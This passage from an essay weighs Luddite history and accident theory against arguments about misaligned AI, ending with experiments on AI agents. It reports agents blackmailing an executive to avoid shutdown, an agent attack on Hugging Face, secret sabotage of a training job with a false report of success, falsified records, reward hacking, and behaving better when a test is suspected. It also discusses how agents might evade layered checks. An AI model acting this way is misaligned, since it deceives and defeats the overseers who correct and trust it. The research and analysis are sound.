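Some of the farmers who gained from threshing machines were half-hearted about them. Hobsbawm reports that farmers around Hindon in Wiltshire put their machines out in the open for the rioters to destroy, and that several magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. The labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but the threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale.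 Hobsbawm could not determine how much of that was due to the rioters and how much to farmers who had never much wanted the machines.

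## What the machine-breaking comparison can show about AI

Since 2023 several writers have applied the revised history of the Luddites to AI. The best known is Brian Merchant, a technology journalist whose book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) traces today's rebellion against big technology companies to the Luddite risings. In the Current Affairs interview *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), he said that Luddism is about "questioning who machinery serves". He defends workers who expect AI to replace them or make their jobs worse.

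*We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, urges journalists, academics, policymakers and educators to ask who decides what AI is for and who is harmed by it. It also advises policymakers to "regulate deployment, not just development". *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson, more narrowly uses the textile trades to dispute the belief that higher productivity always raises wages. Posts written for AI safety readers mostly draw tactical lessons, such as organizing while employers still need the workers.

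Put into steps, the argument that some readers take from this history runs as follows:

1. Observers mistook a dispute over how employers used machines for a dispute with the machines.
2. The mistake suited the owners and the state.
3. People who talk about dangerous AI are repeating it.
4. So attention should move from AI systems to the companies that deploy them.

Merchant and Brookings both defend the claims about the Luddites, but the history alone is not enough to support conclusions about dangerous AI.

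### Whether the machines mattered

Merchant's interviewer read out a line from the book saying that workmen disliked machines because of "the use to which they were being put". That describes the Midlands knitters well, but the croppers and cotton weavers wanted particular machines gone. In one of Merchant's own stories, Edmund Cartwright, who invented the power loom, sent it to some weavers for comments, and they refused to touch it because they could see that he meant to automate their work. Merchant counts this as an objection to the loom's purpose, but the loom had no other purpose, so the weavers were also rejecting the machine itself.

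Acemoglu and Johnson's evidence also keeps the machines in the explanation. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 new machines had cut that to 300 hours. Yet after some riots in 1779, workers stopped trying to keep spinning machines out. Cheap yarn had created a boom in weaving by hand, and many former spinners took it up. When power looms began to displace the handloom weavers in the 1810s, no comparable trade was waiting for them. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. (That period includes the wartime slump and begins before steam looms were profitable, so the looms may not explain the whole fall.)

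Politics alone can't easily explain why the two trades fared so differently. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, so spinners and weavers were about equally powerless in Parliament. But the machines differed in how they affected the demand for other people's work.

An employer decides whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, and average output per worker is a poor guide to that. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and then two people minding power looms make the same 100. Output per worker has risen from 10 pieces to 50. But if the mill can't sell more than 100 pieces, a third loom-minder is worth nothing to it, and eight weavers are looking for work.

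The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though they can't point to a particular moment. They conclude that workers share in the gains from a technology only when it creates demand for their labour and the workers have enough power to claim a share. They expect both conditions to matter for AI.

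### Who gained from the mistake

The podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) covers how "Luddite" became an insult. Merchant believes this was deliberate, because it helped the state and the industrialists to make anyone who opposed the factories look foolish.

Portraying the knitters as merely confused had a clear benefit, because nobody then had to consider paying them the old prices. There is less evidence that anyone planned this. The government of 1811 knew that the dispute was over terms and sent troops anyway, and Hobsbawm's list of those who later kept the picture of confused knitters alive included moderate socialists.

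Even people with little to gain compare opponents of AI to Luddites. Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI* recalls an essay by the novelist Stephen King, written after he learned that his books had helped to train a language model. King said he would not forbid such use, and compared anyone who would to "a Luddite trying to stop industrial progress". King himself had grounds for complaint, so self-interest doesn't explain the remark.

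### Warnings about dangerous AI

The comparison fits warnings about dangerous AI badly. In 1812 defenders of machinery, such as the writer of the Manchester handbill, argued that machines did no harm. Someone who warns that an AI system could escape its developers' control is saying nearly the opposite, and may well be called a Luddite for it. Bowman's (2026) history of the word for the American broadcaster NPR, *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today*, ran with a photograph of a protester outside OpenAI's headquarters at a demonstration for a pause in AI development.

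Another difference is that the Victorian writers' mistake was about what the Luddites wanted, and historians corrected it by studying the Luddites' letters and targets. Whether an AI model has a harmful disposition is a question about the model, so studying the motives of the people who raise it can't answer it.

The Brookings essay is more convincing about vocabulary. It asks journalists to write "error" instead of "hallucination" when a chatbot invents something, because the industry's word makes a program sound like a person and hides a fault that regulators could measure. That seems like good advice, but an error rate is still a property of the model, so the plainer word still places the fault in the model rather than the company.

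Fear of AI does not obviously draw attention away from companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic, attended by between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One protester had a sign wishing for the destruction of the company's chips, but the movement demands that chief executives commit to a pause if their rivals do too.

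The 2026 newsletter issue *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, discusses a bill that responds to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The case for the bill was that a model had "gone rogue", but it places the duties on companies, which would have to be able to shut a model down in a crisis and could face fines of around $20 million a day. The newsletter's author thinks a large developer could easily afford those fines if the alternative was to stop selling its model.

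Some competition for attention does exist. According to Transformer, safety advocates have long worried that taking up jobs or surveillance would push extinction risk out of legislation, and the commentator Anton Leicht still does. Presumably a focus on extinction could also push out jobs and surveillance. There is little sign of that among the general public, since extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in a poll that Transformer cites. Policymakers may be different, since safety researchers have had more direct access to them.

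Shifting attention to deployers may also let an AI developer escape questions about how it trained its model. A hosier who owned a knitting frame decided how to use it, and the frame's builder played no further part, but an AI developer often keeps running and altering the model that deployers use.

### A loom had no aims

A power loom could injure the person working it, but it could not plan or do anything outside its own frame. An AI agent can choose steps that nobody specified, find a password that nobody meant it to have, and use it on another company's computers. The history of the Luddites can't show whether a system that plans and acts can itself be a source of harm, because no such systems existed in 1812.

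The comparison has the same problem as a sample of firms that all use one AI model. Textile machines differed in what they made and whose work they replaced, but none had a disposition to get around its owner's instructions, so a historian could study every mill in England and find no harm from badly disposed machines. Merchant told Bateman that over 200 years of automation the real question has been what management can do with a technology, not how powerful it is. That may be a fair summary of machines that did nothing until somebody ran them, but it is little help in understanding machines that make their own decisions.

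Someone who likes the comparison can accept all of this and still make a more modest claim. The Luddites' history can help us think about descriptions of harm and who gains from them, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Some critics now argue that talk of rogue AI shields the companies that build it. In an analogy quoted by Transformer, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

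But a description can be true even if it serves someone's interests. Mill owners gained from calling the Luddites violent, and Luddites did shoot William Horsfall.

### Arrangements built into a design

Many Marxists have held that technology is at worst neutral and that what matters is whether labour or capital controls it, as Gavin Mueller notes in a book about the Luddites that the Australian magazine Overland discussed alongside Merchant's. The American political theorist Langdon Winner thought this kind of view was a useful correction that people took too far. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he agreed that one should look behind a machine for the people who built it and put it to use. But he argued that the machine's own features also matter, because a design can build in a social arrangement.

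One of his examples is the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could run in its foundry, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting the moulders' union and saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organized the union. The castings were worse and cost more than before, and the company gave up the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

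McCormick's use of moulding machines against the skilled moulders' union depended on both his purpose and the machines' design. The machines had no aims of their own, but they would have been useless against the union if they had still needed skilled moulders.

Winner thought such effects could occur without anyone planning them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, a price only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Similarly, OpenAI chose the training changes in the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it did not want that result.

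Winner's best-known example has held up less well. Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York, built about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to Winner, Moses made them too low for buses so that poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, could not reach his park at Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in a 1974 biography of Moses, at least one of them given almost half a century after the event. Joerges found that American parkways generally banned buses and trucks anyway, and that other roads led to the beaches. He also collected errors that scholars had made in retelling the story. Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, later made another by placing the bridges on the Long Island Expressway, a different road.

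Joerges may have been too quick to clear Moses. The planning historian Thomas Campanella compared bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on earlier parkways. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that Moses's were substantially lower, averaging just under nine feet eastbound. So he may well have wanted to keep buses out. Even then, it is hard to say what the bridges achieved, because either the ban or the low bridges would have kept buses out without the other.

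Joerges concluded from the case that the power of built things lies in the rules about who may use them and how, and hardly ever in their shape. The bus ban supports him, but McCormick's machines are a better example for Winner because the purpose behind them is documented and their design had an effect.

Winner also distinguished between designs that could easily have been different and technologies that force a certain arrangement on anyone who adopts them. He thought the atom bomb was in the second group because any government that has one needs a strict chain of command. A harmful disposition in an AI model could be of either kind. If every known way of training a capable agent produces that disposition, the important decision is whether to build or deploy such agents at all.

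That choice depends on evidence about models, which historians of the Luddites can't provide. They do give readers a reason to ask who would benefit if people believed any given account of an AI harm, including the institutional one. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder's version suited his own company, and his critics' version suited the firms that had supplied the coding tool and the storage, but this doesn't show which version was right.

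## Theoretical arguments for each account

Both accounts rest on theories older than today's AI agents. Years before machines with goals existed, writers worried about misalignment asked what any such machine would have reason to do. The institutional arguments come largely from sociologists and engineers who studied accidents in nuclear power, chemical plants and spaceflight, fields whose machines had no goals.

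The misalignment argument has four premises:

1. Training gives a system whatever habits earn a high score, and the score only approximates what its developers want.
2. A capable system takes the goals it learned in training into settings where nobody has tested it.
3. A few means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal, so most such systems will pursue them.
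4. The danger therefore travels with the system into any institution that uses it.

Critics have objected to all of them.

### Scores and intentions

Developers can't write down everything they want from a system, so they reward something they can measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that current methods have the same weakness, because each trains a model on a limited set of ratings, examples or written principles that stand in for what people want.

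Thorstad thinks the tomato agent is a poor guide to advanced systems, which understand language and a good deal of morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

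But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalises this point as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so behaviour under pressure is better evidence. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and carried on.

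Ignoring the limits of a task falls far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad's main objection is that small misalignments, such as valuing green tea slightly too highly, don't make large ones likely. He thinks small ones are almost certain.

### Goals outside the training setting

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can remain capable in a new setting but no longer pursue the intended goal. It draws on cases such as an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still steered skilfully around the obstacles to the right-hand end, ignoring the coin. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

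Thorstad replies that these agents were trained on very little of the world. A language model is trained on a large share of what people have written, so it is less likely to confuse a goal with something that merely accompanied it in training. That seems right, but the remaining errors will tend to appear in unusual situations, which developers are least likely to have tested.

It is also unclear whether AI systems have goals in the sense the argument needs. Omohundro (2009) argued in a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, that advanced systems would come to have them, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste money, so a system that could improve itself would remove such loops. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the misalignment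 argument but doubts this step. Pierucci and colleagues cite tests in which larger language models made more consistent choices than smaller ones. Consistency could also be beneficial, since a model that has firmly learned to ask before deleting anything will keep doing so when a different firm deploys it.

### Similar means for different goals

Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources. Omohundro (2016) later condensed the shutdown argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

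Bostrom gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the general claim that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One such aim is keeping the same goals. An agent that lets people change its goal is less likely to achieve the present one, which gives it a reason to resist retraining. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because an agent can have good reasons to do something without having a drive to do it, as most adults do when they file a tax return.

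Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. Money would help him with many of his own, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument must therefore also show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

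In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and enter one of nine rooms. Nobody knows how it ranks these ten outcomes, so every ranking is treated as equally likely. Shutdown comes first in one ranking out of ten, so nine agents in ten would stay on. The theorem is that if one choice keeps more outcomes within reach than another, it is the better choice for at least as many ways of shuffling the agent's rewards as the other is.

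Thorstad objects that the answer depends on how one counts the results. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with a closed region, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep, in any of ninety ways. There are now 99 possible results, and one of the sheep-counting results comes top in 90 of every 99 rankings. If the counting argument is sound, most agents will go to Dreamland and stay there, so developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a clever agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, then counting results isn't a good way to predict its behaviour. Training also doesn't assign goals at random.

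Tarsney's more general treatment also finds limits. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options:

- It can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely.
- It can favour one outcome, which then has a 3 in 12 chance, while each of the others has a 1 in 12 chance.

An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest should rule that outcome out, which raises its chance of being content from 11 in 12 to certainty. An agent that wants only one outcome should favour it, which raises its chance of success from 11% to 25%. Which option is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals.

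Near-absolute power is different, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome would be useful to almost any agent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour fairly well when an AI has a good chance of getting that much power. It predicts much less in a world with many strong rivals, where trying to seize power is risky.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would only bias agents towards such choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a form of convergence against Gallow but concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size is not enough to make a prediction.

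### Whether the danger travels

Organizations usually supervise unreliable workers and limit their access. Omohundro thought that this would fail with a sufficiently intelligent system, which would treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. A system that expected correction would also have a reason to hide its aims. If it did, a firm could run its safeguards exactly as planned and still misunderstand the system it was supervising.

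However, the theory itself makes the institution relevant. Tarsney's conclusion depends on how much power an agent could realistically get, which an organization partly controls through the passwords and budgets it hands out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly hold in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the value of staying switched on depends on both the system and the constraints around it.

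Defenders of the misalignment account can reply that agents need access to be useful, so firms will keep granting it. The premise is therefore more plausible in a weaker form. A model with a bad disposition keeps it wherever it is deployed, but whether it does serious harm there depends on what the agent can access and whether the safeguards still work against an agent trying to evade them.

### Accidents without a culprit

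Institutional theories begin with accidents that no person or machine intended. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a series of small faults. Pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

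In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow recalls writing a position paper on the accident and deciding that the usual analysis of power in organizations could not explain it. His 1984 book of the same name argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that meet two conditions:

- **Interactive complexity.** Parts of the system affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see.
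- **Tight coupling.** Once a process starts, it has to run its course within a certain time, so there is little chance to pause or substitute one part for another.

A system can meet one condition without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody else can take the class if a lecturer is ill. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a review for people who work on patient safety, describes many health care organizations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled too.

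Perrow used *normal accident* to mean an inevitable one, which may still be rare. *Book Review*, a page hosted by Ohio University, quotes his explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow suggested that if a system with inevitable accidents could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps it should not exist.

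Perrow's theory fits awkwardly with the rest of the institutional account because it locates the cause in the structure of a technology, which even an excellent manager may be unable to change. Large teams of AI agents that share tools and messages, like those in the Hugging Face attack, may well meet both of Perrow's conditions, complex interactions and tight coupling.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others replied with examples of dangerous work that almost never goes wrong. They studied air traffic control, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets at short intervals. They called these *high-reliability organizations*. Such organizations train constantly, have several people check the same thing, let junior staff stop an operation, and thank people for reporting their own mistakes. On this view, complexity makes accidents likely only in organizations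 that have not learned to handle it.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these findings apply to complex, high-risk systems. An aircraft carrier's crew can wave off a landing and have the pilot try again, so the work is less tightly coupled than it looks. The crew also does much the same job every day. AI developers rarely have that advantage, because the system they are learning to operate may be obsolete within months.

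### Challenger and the acceptance of warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different way that disasters happen in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 and killed all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any, but they analysed the damage and judged that the seal had enough margin, and the flights continued. Similar damage on later flights looked familiar to them.

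On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The evidence looked weaker than it was because the engineers had considered only the flights with O-ring damage. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the undamaged flights too, and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

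Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, argues that managers under schedule pressure mostly followed NASA's rules rather than knowingly risking seven lives. Over the years, each decision to accept some damage had become the standard for judging the next, until people inside the programme no longer saw a deviation. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. It can happen without anyone knowingly doing wrong, and replacing the people in charge may not stop it.

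The main weakness of the theory is that it relies on hindsight. Every complicated project has known oddities, and most never hurt anyone. An investigator who works backwards from an explosion will always find ignored warnings, so the theory is useful before an accident only if someone can tell which accepted oddities are dangerous. Barkett and colleagues, who see the same process in AI companies, face this difficulty too.

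### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both Perrow and his critics rely too much on the idea of failure. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe. The trade magazine *Control* quotes Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed".

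The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 was probably such an accident. As the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, its sensors most likely picked up the jolt. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines in midair. The legs had moved as expected and the software had met its written requirements, so the mistake was in how the two worked together.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. *System safety* (2018) quotes her book on her method, in which an analyst first identifies what the system must never do, then the people, rules and devices that are supposed to prevent it. This directs attention to slow changes in an organization. The Union Carbide plant at Bhopal had been deteriorating for years before gas escaped in 1984 and killed at least 2,000 people. By then, almost any small departure from routine could have caused an accident,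 yet the Indian government blamed badly performed maintenance.

Leveson's theory allows for misalignment, because a system in her sense includes the AI model. A model that looks for ways around its instructions is another part of the system to control, and a difficult one. But under her theory, no one can declare a model safe without knowing who will use it and how.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2024 essay that safety, with a few exceptions, is not a property of a model. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to a company's staff may be a manager or a fraudster. The text can be identical in both cases, and the danger may lie in a link that is never shown to the model. Because the model lacks the information to decide which request to refuse, Kapoor and Narayanan recommended relying mainly on defences elsewhere, such as email filters.

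The example works well for misuse, but less well for an agent that deletes a client's records after being told to ask first, because no missing fact about the user would have made the deletion acceptable. Their longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, deals with agents more directly, arguing that organizations will normally give a system power over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. This is plausible for a hospital buying diagnostic software, but less so for a company that expects to lose its customers if it waits. Großmann agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that people and institutions shape the effects of AI, but adds that institutions change in response to new capabilities and incentives.

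In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, took a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. They recommend institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Someone can therefore hold the institutional account without believing that AI is weak or slow to improve.

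### Processes that nobody steers

Vaughan and Leveson's theories usually trace harm to an organization that could have acted differently. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a catastrophe that no single organization could prevent. In his story, companies automate their management one after another because automated firms work faster and cheaper. These firms trade mostly with each other, too fast for people to follow. If a board tries to slow its company down, the company loses business to the others. Eventually the automated economy uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and clean water.

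Critch called these *robust agent-agnostic processes*, meaning that they reach much the same result whichever agents take part. If one company withdraws, another takes its place, as happened when a master dresser in Yorkshire refused to buy shearing frames.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that this was still a failure of alignment. An AI that truly served a company's owners would warn them where things were heading and help them avoid it. Critch's defenders can answer that a warning is of little use to owners who cannot act on it alone. The disagreement is partly about whether an aligned system should be loyal to one owner or achieve good results for everyone together.

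Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not carry over from parts to wholes. One of his examples involves only one program. If software sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send still more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over their institutions even if no AI system disobeys anyone. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to insist on it. These effects reinforce one another. For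 example, companies that no longer depend on human workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to stop them.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over work does not by itself mean losing control. People might keep the right to take decisions back and institutions that can enforce it. Retired people, for example, have votes and pensions although no employer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that those institutions developed when most people were still needed. We have no example of a society where hardly anyone was needed, so the argument is difficult to test.

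### A race between developers

The two accounts overlap on the question of how much danger developers will accept. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) describes how competition can lead a developer to release a misaligned model before anyone has tested it properly.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

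Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all teams have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI would succeed with probability *s* whoever built it, and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. No team has a reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

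*s* × *e* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*).

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Economists call such a point a Nash equilibrium.

With two teams and µ equal to 1, an *e* of 0.5 gives *s* = 1 and no risk of disaster. If *e* rises to 1, both teams cut their safety to 0.5, and the first powerful AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, even though the technology is the same. The teams don't benefit from the risk, because each still wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety. With five such teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

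Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For two teams and µ equal to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know they are behind, or that a rival is close, have more reason to take risks. This result may not hold in richer models. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to agree on a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

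Another assumption in the model is that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If the chance were only 10%, two teams with *e* equal to 1 would skip precautions entirely, because a better chance of winning would be worth far more to them than the small extra risk. They would do the same with *e* at 0.5. The overall risk would be 10%, compared with 50% in the original case. The technology therefore sets the maximum risk, and how much of it the teams accept depends on their rivalry.

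More danger can also make developers more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two companies develop AI either safely or unsafely, and a company that always chooses the unsafe way risks losing everything it has earned. For companies that never change their approach, the results are as follows:

- If the risk is below about 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe.
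- If it is between 51.5% and 92.1%, both being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria, so each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- If it is above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

In this game, the careless company bears the loss itself. A developer whose mistakes fall mostly on other people would need a stronger reason to be careful.

Other models make a race look less inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. At intermediate levels of danger, they can settle into either constant racing or a slower pattern in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Faster safety research and more patience favour the slower pattern, but constant racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can. *Are we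 Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In its model, if the race ends safely, the losing country still gets part of the prize. If that part is large, coming second is better than taking a serious risk to come first.

Each of these models assumes a value for how dangerous an AI built in haste would be. The misalignment argument is an attempt to estimate that value.

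### Where the predictions differ

The theories differ on what should come before an accident. Vaughan's implies anomalies that people noticed, discussed and came to accept, while Perrow's implies an unforeseen combination of small faults. If a misaligned system is capable enough to hide its aims, there may be few warnings of either kind, and its behaviour should get worse when it believes it is unobserved. An aligned system in a badly run firm has no reason to behave differently when unobserved.

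The accounts also disagree about extra safeguards. Suppose a firm has two independent checks, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If the harmful actions are ordinary mistakes, about 1% of them will get past both checks. An agent trying to evade the checks will look for actions that both miss, so the true figure could be far higher, and failures should cluster around the gaps in the firm's defences. Perrow would expect the second check to sometimes cause accidents of its own, for instance when each reviewer assumes that the other has looked.

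In another test, experimenters can vary what an agent would gain by breaking rules while keeping its instructions and supervision the same. If instrumental convergence describes real systems, the agent should break rules more often when doing so would bring it lasting control over its situation, and less often when the gain is small or strong rivals stand in the way. An agent that is merely confused or poorly instructed should make about as many mistakes in either case.

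The theories of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues make a prediction that would take much longer to check. If misalignment is the main source of severe harm, making AI systems more faithful to their owners should remove most of the danger. But if Critch and Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose influence over their economies and governments even while every AI system did what its owner asked.

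## Experiments that vary the model or the organization

Unlike an accident investigator, an experimenter can rerun an incident with one thing changed. Suppose researchers give the accounting firm's storage job to ten AI models with the same instructions and permissions. If some models delete the client's folder and others stop to ask, the difference comes from the models. The researchers could instead isolate the firms' effect by giving one model to ten firms with different permissions and checks.

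The result also depends on what the researchers keep fixed. In the two-by-two example, a bad disposition added far more risk at a firm with weak safeguards than at one with strong safeguards. Researchers have to test all four combinations to learn how model and firm interact, and few do.

### Same scenario, different models

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Nobody suggests that the model use the affair against him. Other scenarios gave models the chance to leak secrets or to let an executive die.

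Leading models blackmailed the executive in 80% to 96% of runs, according to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a follow-up that put seven smaller models through the same scenario. Among those, Google's Gemma 3 12B did so in 28% of runs and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. The scenario was the same, so the spread comes from the models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama is almost six times as large as Gemma. (A model that never blackmails anyone may be well behaved, or it may be too weak to work out the plan.)

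Developers can change these blackmail rates. Claude Opus 4 had one of the highest, at 96%. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0%, and Anthropic has reported similar progress in the system cards, or safety reports, it publishes with new models. But some of the improvement may come from models recognizing the test. In the 2025 study, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later experiment that suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, still far below Opus 4's 96%.

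The 2026 study used new scenarios. In one, the model is a research agent on a team at an AI company. The team plans to remove the internal features that another model uses to report on itself, and the project lead has overruled the agent's objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros where the training job would look first. The job ran for three hours and made none of the intended changes, but Gemini reported success. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks the agent to tidy records that show a $35,000 payment to himself.

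Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the training job | Openly blocked or altered it | Falsified the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
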